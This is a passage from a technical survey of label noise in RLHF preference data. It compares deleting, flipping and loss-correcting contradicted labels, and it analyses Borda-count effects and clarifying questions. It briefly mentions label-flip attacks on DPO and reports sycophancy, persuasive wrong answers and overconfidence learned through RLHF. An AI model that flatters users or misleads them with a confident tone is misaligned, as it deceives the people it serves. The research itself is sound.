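A team can delete or flip the labels that a reward model contradicts. Under the simple formula with a = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, deletion leaves 74 of every 100 labels, of which 2 are wrong, so the error rate falls from 20 to under 3 per cent. Flipping makes every label match the model's choice, so the error rate becomes the model's, which is 10 per cent. With a weaker model (a = 0.8) and better raters (ε = 0.1), flipping doubles the error rate from 10 to 20 per cent, while deletion still reduces it to under 3 per cent.

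In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared removing suspect labels with flipping them, using real data. A label was suspect if most of six reward models rejected it. They then trained a language model on the resulting data with DPO and scored its responses with another reward model.

| Dataset | No cleaning | Rejected labels removed | Rejected labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
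| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Removing the contradicted labels worked better than flipping them on all four datasets, and flipping was worse than no cleaning on three, so many of these labels were probably not simple reversals. When the researchers acted only on labels that the whole committee rejected, flipping worked better than removal on HH-RLHF, which fits the many clear mistakes that Yeh and colleagues found there. But the results are erratic. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing only the unanimously rejected labels cut the score by about half. The scores also came from a reward model, which may favour data cleaned by similar models.

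Liu and colleagues had more success with flipping. They started with 40 million pairs and kept 26 million for training. If their best reward model agreed with a label, they generally kept the label without another check. If not, LLM judges decided, guided by similar examples that people had labelled. Adding flipped pairs from the discarded 14 million raised the average score on seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6. This suggests that many discarded labels were reversed, but the researchers do not report how many were reversed and how many were merely unclear.

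Their smaller experiments suggest that a recheck helps most when it brings in new information. Filtering by LLM judges alone raised the benchmark average by only 0.1 points. Filtering by people who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised it by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when people also had notes on what a good response needed, and 3.2 points when they had search engines, code execution and AI assistants as well.

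Deleting the labels that a reward model contradicts may remove the most useful correct labels, even when most of the deleted labels are wrong. In the example with a = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, deletion removes 18 wrong labels and 8 correct ones out of every 100. The model was wrong in those 8 cases, so the labels could have corrected it. The 2 wrong labels that the model agrees with stay in the data.

The loss is greater when raters differ in taste. If 30 per cent of raters prefer short answers and the reward model predicts the majority's choice, the filter deletes every label from that minority. Measured agreement rises from 70 to 100 per cent, although the model has not improved. A higher score on cleaned data is therefore weak evidence that cleaning worked. Yeh and colleagues report that accuracy rose from 72 per cent with the original data to 83 per cent with their cleaned version, but some of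 that gain could come from labels that are easier for any similar model to predict.

When Song and colleagues deleted flagged pairs without using Gemini's verdicts, they lost 8,344 pairs, including 4,969 that Gemini had judged consistent with their neighbours. Accuracy on the test labels rose by only 0.3 points, compared with 0.5 when they followed the verdicts and flipped most of the confirmed errors.

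They also exempted unusual prompts from deletion, defined as those that appear on at most one other prompt's list of 15 nearest neighbours. This protects a lone question about an obscure topic, but not an unusual preference on a common question, such as a label from someone who wants a short answer when most raters want a long one.

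## What do methods for noisy labels assume, and when do they work?

A team can keep all the labels that a reward model contradicts, rather than deleting or flipping them, and change the training loss to allow for errors. This requires a noise model, which describes how errors get into the labels. Nearly all noise models for preference data assume that each comparison has a clean label, and that the dataset contains either that label or its reverse. They differ in what determines the chance of a flip.

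### Random flips at a known rate

In the simplest model, every label flips with the same probability ε, which is below one half and does not depend on the prompt or the responses. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, adapted a correction for such flips from earlier work on classification. Write L(w, l) for the ordinary DPO loss when the label names w as the winner and l as the loser. The corrected loss is

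[(1 − ε)L(w, l) − εL(l, w)] / (1 − 2ε)

The second term subtracts part of the loss that the opposite label would have produced. To see why this works, suppose that the clean label favours A over B. Two things can happen:

- With probability 1 − ε, the dataset records the clean label, and the corrected loss is [(1 − ε)L(A, B) − εL(B, A)] / (1 − 2ε).
- With probability ε, it records the reverse, and the corrected loss is [(1 − ε)L(B, A) − εL(A, B)] / (1 − 2ε).

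The average is the sum of each loss multiplied by its probability. The coefficients of L(B, A) are −ε(1 − ε) and +ε(1 − ε), so they cancel. The coefficients of L(A, B) add up to (1 − ε)² − ε², which equals 1 − 2ε. Dividing by 1 − 2ε leaves L(A, B), the loss on the clean label. The proof doesn't use the formula for L, so the correction also works for reward models.

With a lead of 2 for A and a flip rate of 0.2, the corrected loss is −0.54 for a correct label and 2.79 for a flipped one. The average is 0.8 × (−0.54) + 0.2 × 2.79, or about 0.13, the same as the ordinary loss on a correct label.

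Label smoothing, an older alternative, adds the reversed loss instead of subtracting it: (1 − ε)L(w, l) + εL(l, w). Mitchell proposed it for DPO in 2023, and Wang and colleagues used it for reward models. The table shows how strongly a single label pushes the two scores apart under each loss when A's score is higher by 2 and ε is 0.2. A negative number means the label pulls them together.

| Loss | Push from a label for A | Push from a label for B |
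|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Label smoothing | −0.08 | 0.68 |
| Corrected loss | 0.45 | 1.21 |

Under the corrected loss, a label that contradicts the current scores has 2.7 times the influence of one that agrees with them, compared with about seven times under ordinary DPO. Suppose the scores favour A, as do 80 per cent of the labels. Each label for A then has a weight of 0.45 and each label against it 1.21, so the net push towards A is 0.8 × 0.45 − 0.2 × 1.21, or 0.12. This is the same as it would be with clean labels. Label smoothing leads to a less confident model, which gives A a probability of only 0.68 even if the clean label always favours A, but still ranks A first.

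The proof is about the average over many possible flips, but a training set usually has one label per pair, so the errors have to cancel across similar pairs. On a single pair, the push never falls below ε/(1 − 2ε), which is a third in this example. The model can therefore keep lowering its loss by widening the lead, even if the label is wrong.

The correction also needs more data. For a simplified class of language models, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the error is at most proportional to √(d/n)/(1 − 2ε), where d is the number of parameters, n the number of labels and ε the flip rate. Matching the bound for clean data takes 2.8 times as many labels at a flip rate of 0.2, and 25 times as many at 0.4.

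The theory treats the flip rate as known, but in practice Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tune it by cross-validation, choosing the value that works best on held-out data. The rate can't be determined from the labels alone, and estimates for HH-RLHF range from about 4 per cent, counting only clear mistakes, to 18 per cent, counting every label that an LLM judge rejected. Overestimating the rate is more dangerous than underestimating it. If the true rate is 0.1 and the team assumes 0.2, the average loss on a pair with a settled winner is 1.17 L(A, B) − 0.17 L(B, A), which keeps falling as A's lead over B grows. If the true rate is 0.2 and the team assumes 0.1, the correction is only incomplete, and the model trains as if 12.5 per cent of labels were still wrong.

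Random flips are also the least harmful kind of label noise. As long as ε is below one half, the response that would get most of the labels without flips still gets most of them, so even ordinary DPO ranks the two responses correctly if it has enough data. The correction mainly restores the margin between them, which the flips shrink.

### One-sided flips and symmetric losses

Raters may make more mistakes when the better response is in one position than when it is in the other. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) allows a different flip rate for each case. In its example, the first response is better in 80 per cent of pairs, and raters label all of these correctly but get half of the others wrong. The overall error rate is 0.2 × 0.5, or 10 per cent. A reward model scores each response without regard to its position,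 so a team can swap positions at random without losing anything. The errors then favour neither position, and the paper treats the noise as equivalent to random flips at 10 per cent.

This step works only if a response's position is unrelated to its content. A rater who favours GPT-4's responses over GPT-3's regardless of quality, one of the paper's examples, can break that condition if GPT-4's response always comes first. Swapping positions doesn't help, because the text may still reveal which model wrote it. If 60 per cent of clean labels favour GPT-3's response to some prompt and raters flip 40 per cent of those, only 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 per cent, of the recorded labels favour it. The majority now favours GPT-4's response, and a loss that treats all labels alike cannot correct this.

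For flips that don't depend on content, Nishimori and colleagues recommend a symmetric loss, which removes the need to know the flip rate. If z is the lead of the labelled winner, a loss ℓ is symmetric when ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) always equals the same constant K. The sigmoid loss 1/(1 + exp(z)) is an example, with K = 1. Its average over flips is

(1 − ε)ℓ(z) + εℓ(−z) = (1 − 2ε)ℓ(z) + εK

Flips therefore shrink the loss and add a constant, but the same scores minimise it. The log loss used in DPO lacks this property.

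Under the sigmoid loss, a label for A and a label for B push the model equally hard, by about 0.10 when A leads by 2 and by less than 0.01 when A leads by 5. A label that strongly contradicts the model therefore has little effect, whether it is wrong or correct. The method also does not learn how strong a preference is. If 70 per cent of clean labels favour A, the sigmoid loss keeps falling as A's lead grows, whereas the log loss is lowest at a lead of 0.85. Nishimori and colleagues prove that a correct ranking is enough for the trained model to improve on its starting point, which is a weaker guarantee than reaching the best model.

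### Flips that depend on the content

Raters probably make more mistakes on long or difficult responses. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, give each pair its own flip probability in a method called FA-DPO. It calculates the probability with logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a number between 0 and 1. The features come from three sources:

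- the average length of the two responses and the difference between their lengths
- perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to the language model, again as an average and a difference
- the scores that DPO implicitly gives the responses, as an average and a difference

If p is the language model's probability for the recorded winner and ε_x the pair's flip probability, the loss is

−log[(1 − ε_x)p + ε_x(1 − p)]

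Training starts with a warm-up phase that focuses on the flip probabilities. Neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise individual wrong labels, so labels that conflict with the language model's preferences early in training can help identify which ones were flipped. Training then alternates between two steps. One adjusts the feature weights to make the recorded labels more probable given the language model's current preferences, and the other updates the language model given the current flip probabilities. A pair with a flip probability of 0.5 has no influence on the language model, and above 0.5 the method trains the model towards the opposite label.

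The proof that FA-DPO learns the same model as it would from clean data requires accurate flip probabilities. The proof that it finds those probabilities quickly requires a language model that already predicts the clean preferences, so each step relies on the other. In practice, the method depends on the strong assumption that a few measured features predict the errors.

FA-DPO's features also leave out which response is longer, though they include the size of the length difference. The method can therefore learn that raters make more mistakes on pairs of unequal length, but it cannot represent a rater who always favours the longer response, because that rater's label is wrong only when the longer response is worse.

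An attacker could choose the flips that do the most damage. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes removing or down-weighting the pairs whose reversal would affect training most. This also reduces the influence of any correct labels among them.

### Which causes leave a clean label?

Clean labels can disagree. In the model of Ray Chowdhury and colleagues, they follow Bradley–Terry, so 30 per cent of them may favour the response with the lower reward. But the model assumes that all raters share the same underlying reward, and it treats any other influence on a label as a flip. Xu and colleagues attribute flips to outside factors, such as distraction or tampering, that act after the rater has formed a preference.

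| What lies behind the label | Is there one clean label? | Closest noise model |
|---|---|---|
| A slip | Yes | Random flips, if slips are equally common on all pairs |
| Position bias | Yes | One-sided flips |
| A false belief | Yes | Content-dependent flips, if the features capture the belief |
| A response failure, correctly marked down | Yes, and the dataset has it | No correction needed |
| An underspecified prompt | One for each reading | None |
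| A taste difference | One for each taste | None |
| No preference | No | A flip probability of 0.5, which removes the pair |

Rater errors therefore fit the assumption, while unclear prompts and differences in taste do not. Applying the corrected loss to an unclear prompt treats the less common reading as a mistake.

Papers on noisy labels often blur this distinction. *RE-PO* lists "inconsistent instructions" and varying expertise as sources of label noise, alongside raters' mistakes. But two raters with different instructions can both label a pair correctly by the criteria they were given. *PLC-DPO* (2026) partly drops the assumption by adding a category for pairs where neither response is favoured, which it says earlier methods pay too little attention to. This helps with non-attitudes, but not with two groups of raters who firmly want different things.

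### Tests with artificial flips

Nobody has a full list of the wrong labels in a real preference dataset, so in most studies researchers add errors themselves. They treat the existing labels as clean, flip a chosen share of the training labels and test the result on labels they left alone. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026), for example, compares methods at flip rates of 0, 20 and 40 per cent. Such tests show whether a method can handle the added flips, but not whether real errors follow the same pattern.

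In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a reward model that doesn't correct for flipped labels. They trained it on HelpSteer2 comparisons with seven levels, from "significantly worse" to "significantly better", and replaced some labels with a random choice among the seven. RewardBench is the predecessor of RewardBench 2. Guessing would score about 0.5 on both benchmarks in the table.

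| Labels replaced | Preferences reversed | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.843 | 0.654 |
| 25% | 11% | 0.804 | 0.655 |
| 50% | 21% | 0.757 | 0.629 |
| 75% | 32% | 0.722 | 0.597 |
| 100% | 43% | 0.532 | 0.452 |

The second column follows from the design, because only three of the seven levels reverse a given preference. Replacing half the labels therefore flips about 21 per cent of all labels and adds some false ties. The reward model still learned a good deal with three quarters of its labels replaced, as expected if random errors leave the majority unchanged.

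In a second test, Afsharrad and colleagues moved labels up or down by one level. The RewardBench score stayed between 0.808 and 0.846, even when they moved every label. This small effect is unsurprising, because a one-level shift can turn a weak preference into a tie but never reverses it. The scores varied by almost 0.04 without a clear trend, so the similar drop after they replaced a quarter of the labels at random could be partly chance.

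Flipped labels do more harm when they follow a pattern than when they are random. In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) compared random flips with flips chosen by response length, which taught the model to prefer shorter responses. They trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, on Anthropic's dataset and measured how often it ranked held-out pairs correctly. The methods they tested included Dr.DPO, which Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, designed for noisy labels. It uses distributionally robust optimisation, which prepares a model for data somewhat different from its training set. Cho and colleagues' own method, GAPO, slightly changes the model's parameters to lower the average lead in a batch of pairs, then gives less weight to pairs whose own lead falls sharply.

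| Labels flipped | Random flips: DPO / Dr.DPO / GAPO | Flips by length: DPO / Dr.DPO / GAPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3 / 66.2 / 66.8 | 63.3 / 66.2 / 66.8 |
| 10% | 62.3 / 65.4 / 65.6 | 51.7 / 62.1 / 63.3 |
| 20% | 62.9 / 64.2 / 64.9 | 54.3 / 49.2 / 58.3 |
| 30% | 58.5 / 62.7 / 62.8 | 54.3 / 48.3 / 56.6 |
| 40% | 57.0 / 58.8 / 59.8 | 52.0 / 44.9 / 52.0 |

With random flips, Dr.DPO beat ordinary DPO at every flip rate. With length-based flips, it did worse than ordinary DPO at rates of 20 per cent and above, and fell below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. This is probably because the flipped labels consistently taught the model to prefer short responses, which made the correct labels favouring long responses look like errors.

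GAPO held up better, but it only tied with ordinary DPO at 40 per cent. It also doesn't identify wrong labels reliably. In another test, Cho and colleagues flipped 20 per cent of the labels at random. Among the fifth of pairs that GAPO weighted least, only 30 per cent had flipped labels.

Xu and colleagues tested FA-DPO on flips that depended on features of the responses. The table shows how often a small model, Pythia-1B, ranked clean test pairs correctly. HH_Golden is a version of Anthropic's data in which the chosen and rejected responses are easy to tell apart.

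| Method | UltraFeedback, 0% / 20% / 40% flips | HH_Golden, 0% / 20% / 40% flips |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 68.2 / 58.6 / 51.9 | 98.9 / 83.5 / 58.6 |
| Label smoothing | 67.2 / 59.0 / 53.9 | 99.2 / 82.5 / 60.9 |
| Corrected loss | 70.1 / 61.7 / 47.7 | 96.8 / 87.8 / 56.8 |
| FA-DPO | 73.1 / 69.8 / 70.8 | 99.6 / 98.1 / 98.8 |

The corrected loss helped when 20 per cent of pairs were flipped but did worse than ordinary DPO at 40 per cent, which shows how much it depends on flips being random. FA-DPO's performance barely dropped, but the test favoured it because Xu and colleagues generated the flips with a logistic model like the one inside FA-DPO, flipping every pair whose score passed a threshold. They made the task harder by limiting FA-DPO to length-based features, but a model can still learn and undo a fixed rule, and human errors are probably less regular.

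Flipped labels can also harm a model much more than its ranking accuracy indicates. On HH_Golden, flipping 10 per cent of the labels lowered ordinary DPO's accuracy from 98.9 to 93.5 per cent, but its win rate against its starting model fell from 87 to 34 per cent. FA-DPO's win rate stayed at 89 per cent.

Some methods do well because they use information from outside the flipped labels. *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (2026) injected flips at rates of up to 40 per cent, and its best variant relied on an external reward model. The injected flips did not affect that reward model's scores, but a mistake that raters commonly make would probably have affected both the preference labels and the reward model's training data.

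### Tests with a dataset's own errors

Tests without artificial flips are less encouraging. In one, shown in the first UltraFeedback column of the table above, Xu and colleagues trained on the full dataset with whatever errors it already had. FA-DPO ranked 73.1 per cent of test pairs correctly, compared with 68.2 for DPO. But when the two models wrote responses, their win rates against the starting model were 66.9 and 67.0 per cent, so better ranking did not lead to better answers. UltraFeedback's labels also come from a language model, so the result is weak evidence of how FA-DPO would handle human mistakes.

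The broadest test is Yeh and Li's benchmark, which compares 13 ways of cleaning preference data on four datasets without flipping any labels itself. The methods include the committee of reward models discussed in the previous section, a single LLM judge, reward models trained on the dataset itself and several rules that don't check the labels. Only one method, removing labels that most of the committee rejected, raised the average reward on all four datasets.

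The benchmark's two measures, win-or-tie rate and average reward, often conflict. Yeh and Li tested 13 cleaning methods on UltraFeedback. Every method produced a model that won or tied at least 58 per cent of comparisons with the model trained on the original data, but ten of them lowered the average reward. Ties count in favour of cleaning, so a rate somewhat above 50 per cent is weak evidence that cleaning helped.

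Yeh and Li also trained models with the corrected loss, before and after cleaning.

| Dataset | DPO, all labels | Corrected loss, all labels | Corrected loss, rejected labels removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 6.00 | 4.24 | 5.39 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 3.66 | 3.79 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 4.90 | 6.04 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 5.81 | 6.16 |

On the original labels, the corrected loss scored below ordinary DPO on every dataset. If random flips were the main problem and the assumed flip rate were right, it should have done better. Cleaning the data also raised its scores on every dataset, so the loss had not corrected for all the faults in the data. The comparison isn't decisive, because the scores came from a reward model and may depend on the assumed flip rate and other training settings.

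Cleaning did not help on every dataset. When Yeh and Li repeated the committee method with five language models, the average reward rose for all five on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. On HelpSteer2, it clearly rose for only one and fell for three. *PORT* (2026) warns that filters based on reward models introduce those models' errors.

Part of the benefit of cleaning may come from better prompts rather than more accurate labels. One of the 13 methods ignores the labels and keeps the 6,000 prompts with the most topic tags, using the number of tags as a measure of complexity. It had the highest win-or-tie rate on HH-RLHF (76 per cent) and PKU-SafeRLHF (78 per cent), and raised the average reward on both.

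Yeh and Li found more direct evidence when they read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the committee had rejected and 50 that it had kept. The kept pairs tended to have clear instructions or specific questions. Many of the rejected ones had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting, a vague question or a request for product descriptions without any product data. The responses to these prompts were usually generic or made up. Flipping the label doesn't fix a poor prompt, and some of the rejected labels were correct, so flipping them would introduce errors. Removing the pair avoids both problems but also removes the evidence that the prompt was unclear.

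## What does reward learning get wrong when the causes are conflated?

A team can remove or repair a pair with an unclear prompt only if it knows that the prompt is the problem. Ordinary reward learning fits one score per response to all the labels without identifying what caused each one. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) works out what such a score represents. It uses the term "hidden context" for anything that influenced a label but is not given to the reward model. Hidden context includes the rater's tastes, reading of the prompt and momentary lapses, as well as the rating instructions.

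In their example, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on college admissions and asks its customers which content they prefer. Most come from well-off families and have no use for information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States pay for college, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. This saves most customers a little reading, but some students never learn how they could afford college. The reward model can't weigh one effect against the other because its data include neither the customers' incomes nor how much the information matters to them.

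The theorems below describe what an idealised reward model learns. Experiments with real reward models test part of this theory, but few studies measure the effects on a trained language model.

### Ranking by Borda count

The Borda count of a response is the average rate at which it wins against the alternatives. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by Borda count, whatever the hidden context. The theorem assumes that labels are unlimited, that every pair is compared equally often and that the reward model can give each response any score.

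The proof rests on what happens when the log loss reaches its minimum. For each response, the win rates that the scores predict must then add up to the observed ones:

Σ predicted P(A over other) = Σ observed share for A over other

A response with a higher score has a higher predicted total, so it must also have a higher observed total. These totals record only how often a response wins, not how much better it is or why raters chose it.

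Real reward models satisfy the assumptions only roughly. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) points out that a reward built as a weighted sum of features cannot reproduce the Borda count in general. Many datasets also have just one pair of responses per prompt, so the model has to generalise from similar prompts and responses.

### Two readings of one prompt

Suppose 60 per cent of raters read "Compute the variance of 2, 4, 6" as a question about a sample, and 40 per cent read it as a question about a whole population. Response A gives only the sample variance, B gives only the population variance, and C gives both and explains when each applies. The utilities in the table measure how well each response serves a user with each reading. C loses a little utility because the user has more to read.

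| Response | Utility for a sample (60%) | Utility for a population (40%) | Average utility | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

If raters always choose the response with the higher utility on their own reading, A wins 60 per cent of the labels against both B and C. C wins 40 per cent against A and 60 per cent against B, an average of 50 per cent. The learned reward therefore ranks A first, even though C has the highest average utility.

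The Bradley–Terry scores that best fit these labels put A only 0.27 above C. Reinforcement learning can turn this small lead into a large difference in behaviour. With a penalty weight β of 0.1, the ideal trained model multiplies the probability of A relative to C by exp(0.27/0.1), or about 15. If all three responses started out equally likely, the trained model would give A, the answer to the more common reading, about 93 per cent of the time. Without the penalty it would always choose A, an outcome that *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) describes as collapse.

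*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) gives a similar case, in which a "compromise candidate" loses under the Borda count although it has the highest utility overall, and it never comes first on any single query. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) instead describes the Borda count as favouring consensus, which might explain why some chatbots give bland, safe answers. The Borda count can do either. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two of five people rank red above green above blue, and three rank blue above red above green. Red wins under Borda, although a majority prefers blue, because nobody puts red last and two people put it first. Nobody puts C last either, but nobody puts it first.

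The ranking of A over C depends on two details of the example. One is the set of responses compared. If the team adds a slightly worse copy of C, the original beats it every time, and C's average win rate rises to 0.67, ahead of A's 0.6. No rater has changed their mind about A and C. The other is how reliably raters notice the small gap between C and the response tailored to their reading. If they prefer the tailored response with probability p, and all their other choices are certain, the average win rates are

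A: (0.6 + 0.6p)/2  C: (2 − p)/2

A comes first only if p is above 87.5 per cent. Some rater inconsistency would therefore help C, because it makes close choices count for less than clear ones.

A noise correction can make matters worse. If a team takes the 40 per cent for mistakes and applies the corrected loss with a flip rate of 0.4, the implied clean preference for A over C is

(0.6 − 0.4) / (1 − 2 × 0.4) = 1

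The same calculation gives 1 for A over B and for C over B. After the correction, the data describe a population that unanimously prefers A to C and C to B. They no longer support the second reading or limit A's lead. A flip rate of 0.2 would raise the preference for A over C to only 67 per cent.

Raters may also have a reason to misreport their preferences, which is a known weakness of the Borda count. If everyone with the population reading falsely labelled C as better than B, C would rise to an average win rate of 0.7 and come first. These raters would then get a response with a utility of 0.8 instead of 0. A retest would not expose the false labels if the raters repeated them.

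### Mixed criteria in a reward model

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their account on HH-RLHF. Raters chose the more helpful response in half of its comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. A reward model trained on both halves is trained without information about which criterion the rater used. The researchers gave their reward models pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, one safe and one harmful, and counted how often each model scored the harmful one higher.

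| Training labels and scoring | Harmful response preferred | Accuracy on helpfulness labels |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, standard reward model | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, range of scores, ranked by average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, range of scores, ranked by low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The models in the last two rows predict a range of scores for each response instead of one number. A helpful but harmful response gets a wide range, because raters judging helpfulness liked it and raters judging harmlessness did not. Ranking by the low end of the range (the 1st percentile) penalises such responses. Predicting a range did not help by itself, since ranking by the average did worse than the standard model.

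Using another version of their method, the researchers also estimated that the responses themselves explained 89 per cent of the variation in utility for the helpfulness labels, 77 per cent for the harmlessness labels and 53 per cent for the two combined. A team can treat a drop like this as a sign that something is missing from the reward model's input, but can't tell from the drop what is missing.

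The experiment supports the claim that mixed criteria affect a reward model's choices, but mixing alone does not account for the 25.1 per cent. Adding the harmlessness labels halved the rate that the helpfulness labels produced. A team that recorded the criterion and trained two reward models would still have to decide how to weigh their scores. The researchers did not train a chatbot with any of these models.

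### Taste treated as error

Majority voting treats a minority taste as a mistake. Xiao, Shi and colleagues defend the usual practice in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (2025). They ask why RLHF works well if the Borda count can pass over a response that a majority prefers to every alternative, and they prove that this cannot happen when each pair has exactly one label. With several labels per pair, taking a majority vote before training also prevents it, because the reward model then ranks responses by how many others they beat.

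This does not protect people with less common tastes or readings. In the variance example, majority voting puts A first, even after the team adds the copy of C. With one label per pair, the "majority" is a single rater's choice. If different raters label the three pairs independently, A wins both its comparisons 36 per cent of the time, C 24 per cent and B 16 per cent. The labels form a cycle in the remaining 24 per cent. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that if 60 per cent of people prefer one response, a model that always gives it does not reflect the preferences of the other 40 per cent.

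Standard training also gives less weight to strong preferences. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) shows that, for normally distributed differences between responses, a rater's influence depends on the average of p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the rater picks the first response. This is 0.25 for a rater who is equally likely to pick either response and about 0.05 for one who is 95 per cent likely to pick the first. Suppose a response has a utility of 1 for 70 per cent of users and −10 for the other 30 per cent, while the alternative has a utility of 0 for everyone. The response's average utility is −2.3, but under the Bradley–Terry model raters still prefer it in 51 per cent of comparisons.

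Their remedy replaces the log loss with one that counts only whether the reward model and the label favour the same response. In a simulation with artificial personas, this reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12 to 8 per cent. The remedy is guaranteed to work only if tastes are spread symmetrically around the average. The two readings of the variance prompt violate that condition, and the new loss would also rank A above C.

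Asking raters to pick a single winner can hide that they would accept several responses. For *Hidden Consensus* (2026), Chua, Lee and colleagues had 20 Malaysian participants accept or reject each response separately. Three people judged three responses to each of 107 prompts on matters such as religion, language and work. On 79 per cent of the prompts, at least two of the three people accepted more than one response. A team that kept only the most accepted response would discard alternatives that also had majority support.

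That figure is weaker evidence of shared viewpoints than it seems. Participants accepted 65 per cent of all responses. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80 per cent of the prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support. When all three people had to accept a response, 21.5 per cent of prompts had more than one such response, compared with 18 per cent expected by chance. The participants' written reasons are better evidence. For a prompt about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three accepted a response with practical advice. Two also accepted one that weighed moral principle against career obligations, and gave coherent reasons.

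Chua and colleagues also report that picking a single winner made response A look dominant, with 57 wins against 36 for B and 14 for C, although participants accepted B most often. But 44 prompts had a first-place tie, so the tie-breaking rule may account for much of A's lead. The researchers did not train a reward model, so their results cannot show how much of the lost information would matter after training.

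Some of the disagreements in the study come from different readings of the prompt rather than different tastes. In the paper's opening example, the answer to a question about Malaysia's independence could be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. A model could give both dates or ask which event the user means, but personalising the answer to the user's tastes would be the wrong fix.

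LLM judges can consistently favour one side of a dispute. On the 21 WildBench prompts that Zhang and colleagues identified as likely disputes over whether to comply or refuse, the benchmark's judge preferred the complying response every time. On MultiPref pairs with the same kind of dispute, a judge favoured compliance in 68 per cent of cases and refusal in 18 per cent.

### Mistakes treated as preferences

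Raters' random slips do the least damage to a reward model's ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda count and average utility rank responses in the same order if hidden context adds independent variation of the same kind to every response. Momentary carelessness may come close to meeting this condition.

Shared false beliefs do not average out, because they lower the scores of the same responses every time. If many raters think that a sample variance divides by the number of values, the reward model learns to favour the answer 8/3 even when the prompt includes the word "sample". It would learn the same thing from raters who simply liked that answer.

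There is some evidence that reward models pick up such patterns from their labels. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* traces several biases to differences between the chosen and rejected responses in the training data. The models in the study preferred the more structured of two responses 89.5 per cent of the time and the longer one 60.1 per cent of the time. These preferences are not necessarily mistaken, because people may like structured or longer responses too. Preferences for vagueness and jargon are more likely to be learned errors, since they often conflicted with people's choices.

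The evidence from trained language models is suggestive but doesn't isolate rater error. The persuasive wrong answers that Wen and colleagues studied and the sycophancy of the GPT-4o update may both have had other causes. Zhou and colleagues (2024), cited by Zhang, Knox and Choi, found evidence that RLHF on single responses encourages overconfidence. This could happen because raters mistake a confident tone for accuracy, or because they can tell the two apart and still like the tone.

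### Unclear prompts treated as bad responses

When a prompt is unclear, the model's best response may be to ask what the user meant. If a rater gives that clarifying question a low rating because it doesn't answer the prompt, reward learning treats the rating as a response failure, even though the problem was in the prompt, and training on it teaches the model to guess.

Zhang and colleagues looked for this bias in LLM judges. They took responses to underspecified prompts from CocoNot, a dataset of requests that a model should not simply fulfil, and used GPT-4o to separate those that asked for clarification from those that covered several readings. An LLM judge rated the clarifying questions 6.94 out of 10 on average and the responses that covered several readings 8.48. They also examined six WildBench cases in which one model asked for clarification instead of answering, and the judge preferred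 a direct answer in five.

The lower score for questions may be reasonable, because giving both variances and saying when each applies takes one turn, while a question makes the user reply first. Covering every reading is less practical when there are dozens of them or when the task is long. The WildBench result is stronger evidence of a bias against asking, but it covers only six cases, and an unbiased judge would prefer the direct answer in at least five of six about 11 per cent of the time.

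The high score for responses that cover several readings also contrasts with C's loss to A in the variance example. The high score came from a part of the test where the judge scored each response separately and did not have to choose between C and a response tailored to one reading. Separate scores can record that C is good under both readings, which a forced choice cannot.

Experiments show that how labels are assigned affects whether language models ask clarifying questions. Zhang, Knox and Choi trained three models that could either ask or answer, using labels based on how the conversation turned out.

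| Base model | Questions on which it asked, before / after | Answer score (F1), before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 12% / 56% | 21.3 / 24.3 |
| Llama 3 | 40% / 57% | 28.2 / 29.1 |
| Gemma | 43% / 61% | 20.3 / 24.6 |

This doesn't prove that ordinary labels suppress clarifying questions, because the researchers did not train the same ask-or-answer models on ordinary labels. They call the link between current labelling practice and the tendency to guess speculative. Their test of a conventional reward model used separate models that always asked, so it covered only the choice of question. Preference training on the conventional labels changed these models' answer scores by +2.4, −0.6 and +0.7 points, while training on labels based on the outcome raised them by 5.0 to 6.9. A label assigned before the user replies therefore seems to carry little information about which question is useful.

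*Let Me Clarify* (2026) reports that clarifying behaviour "remains scarce in practice". Low ratings for clarifying questions might explain this, but the example answers that models learn from before RLHF might also contain few such questions.

### When does conflation do little harm?

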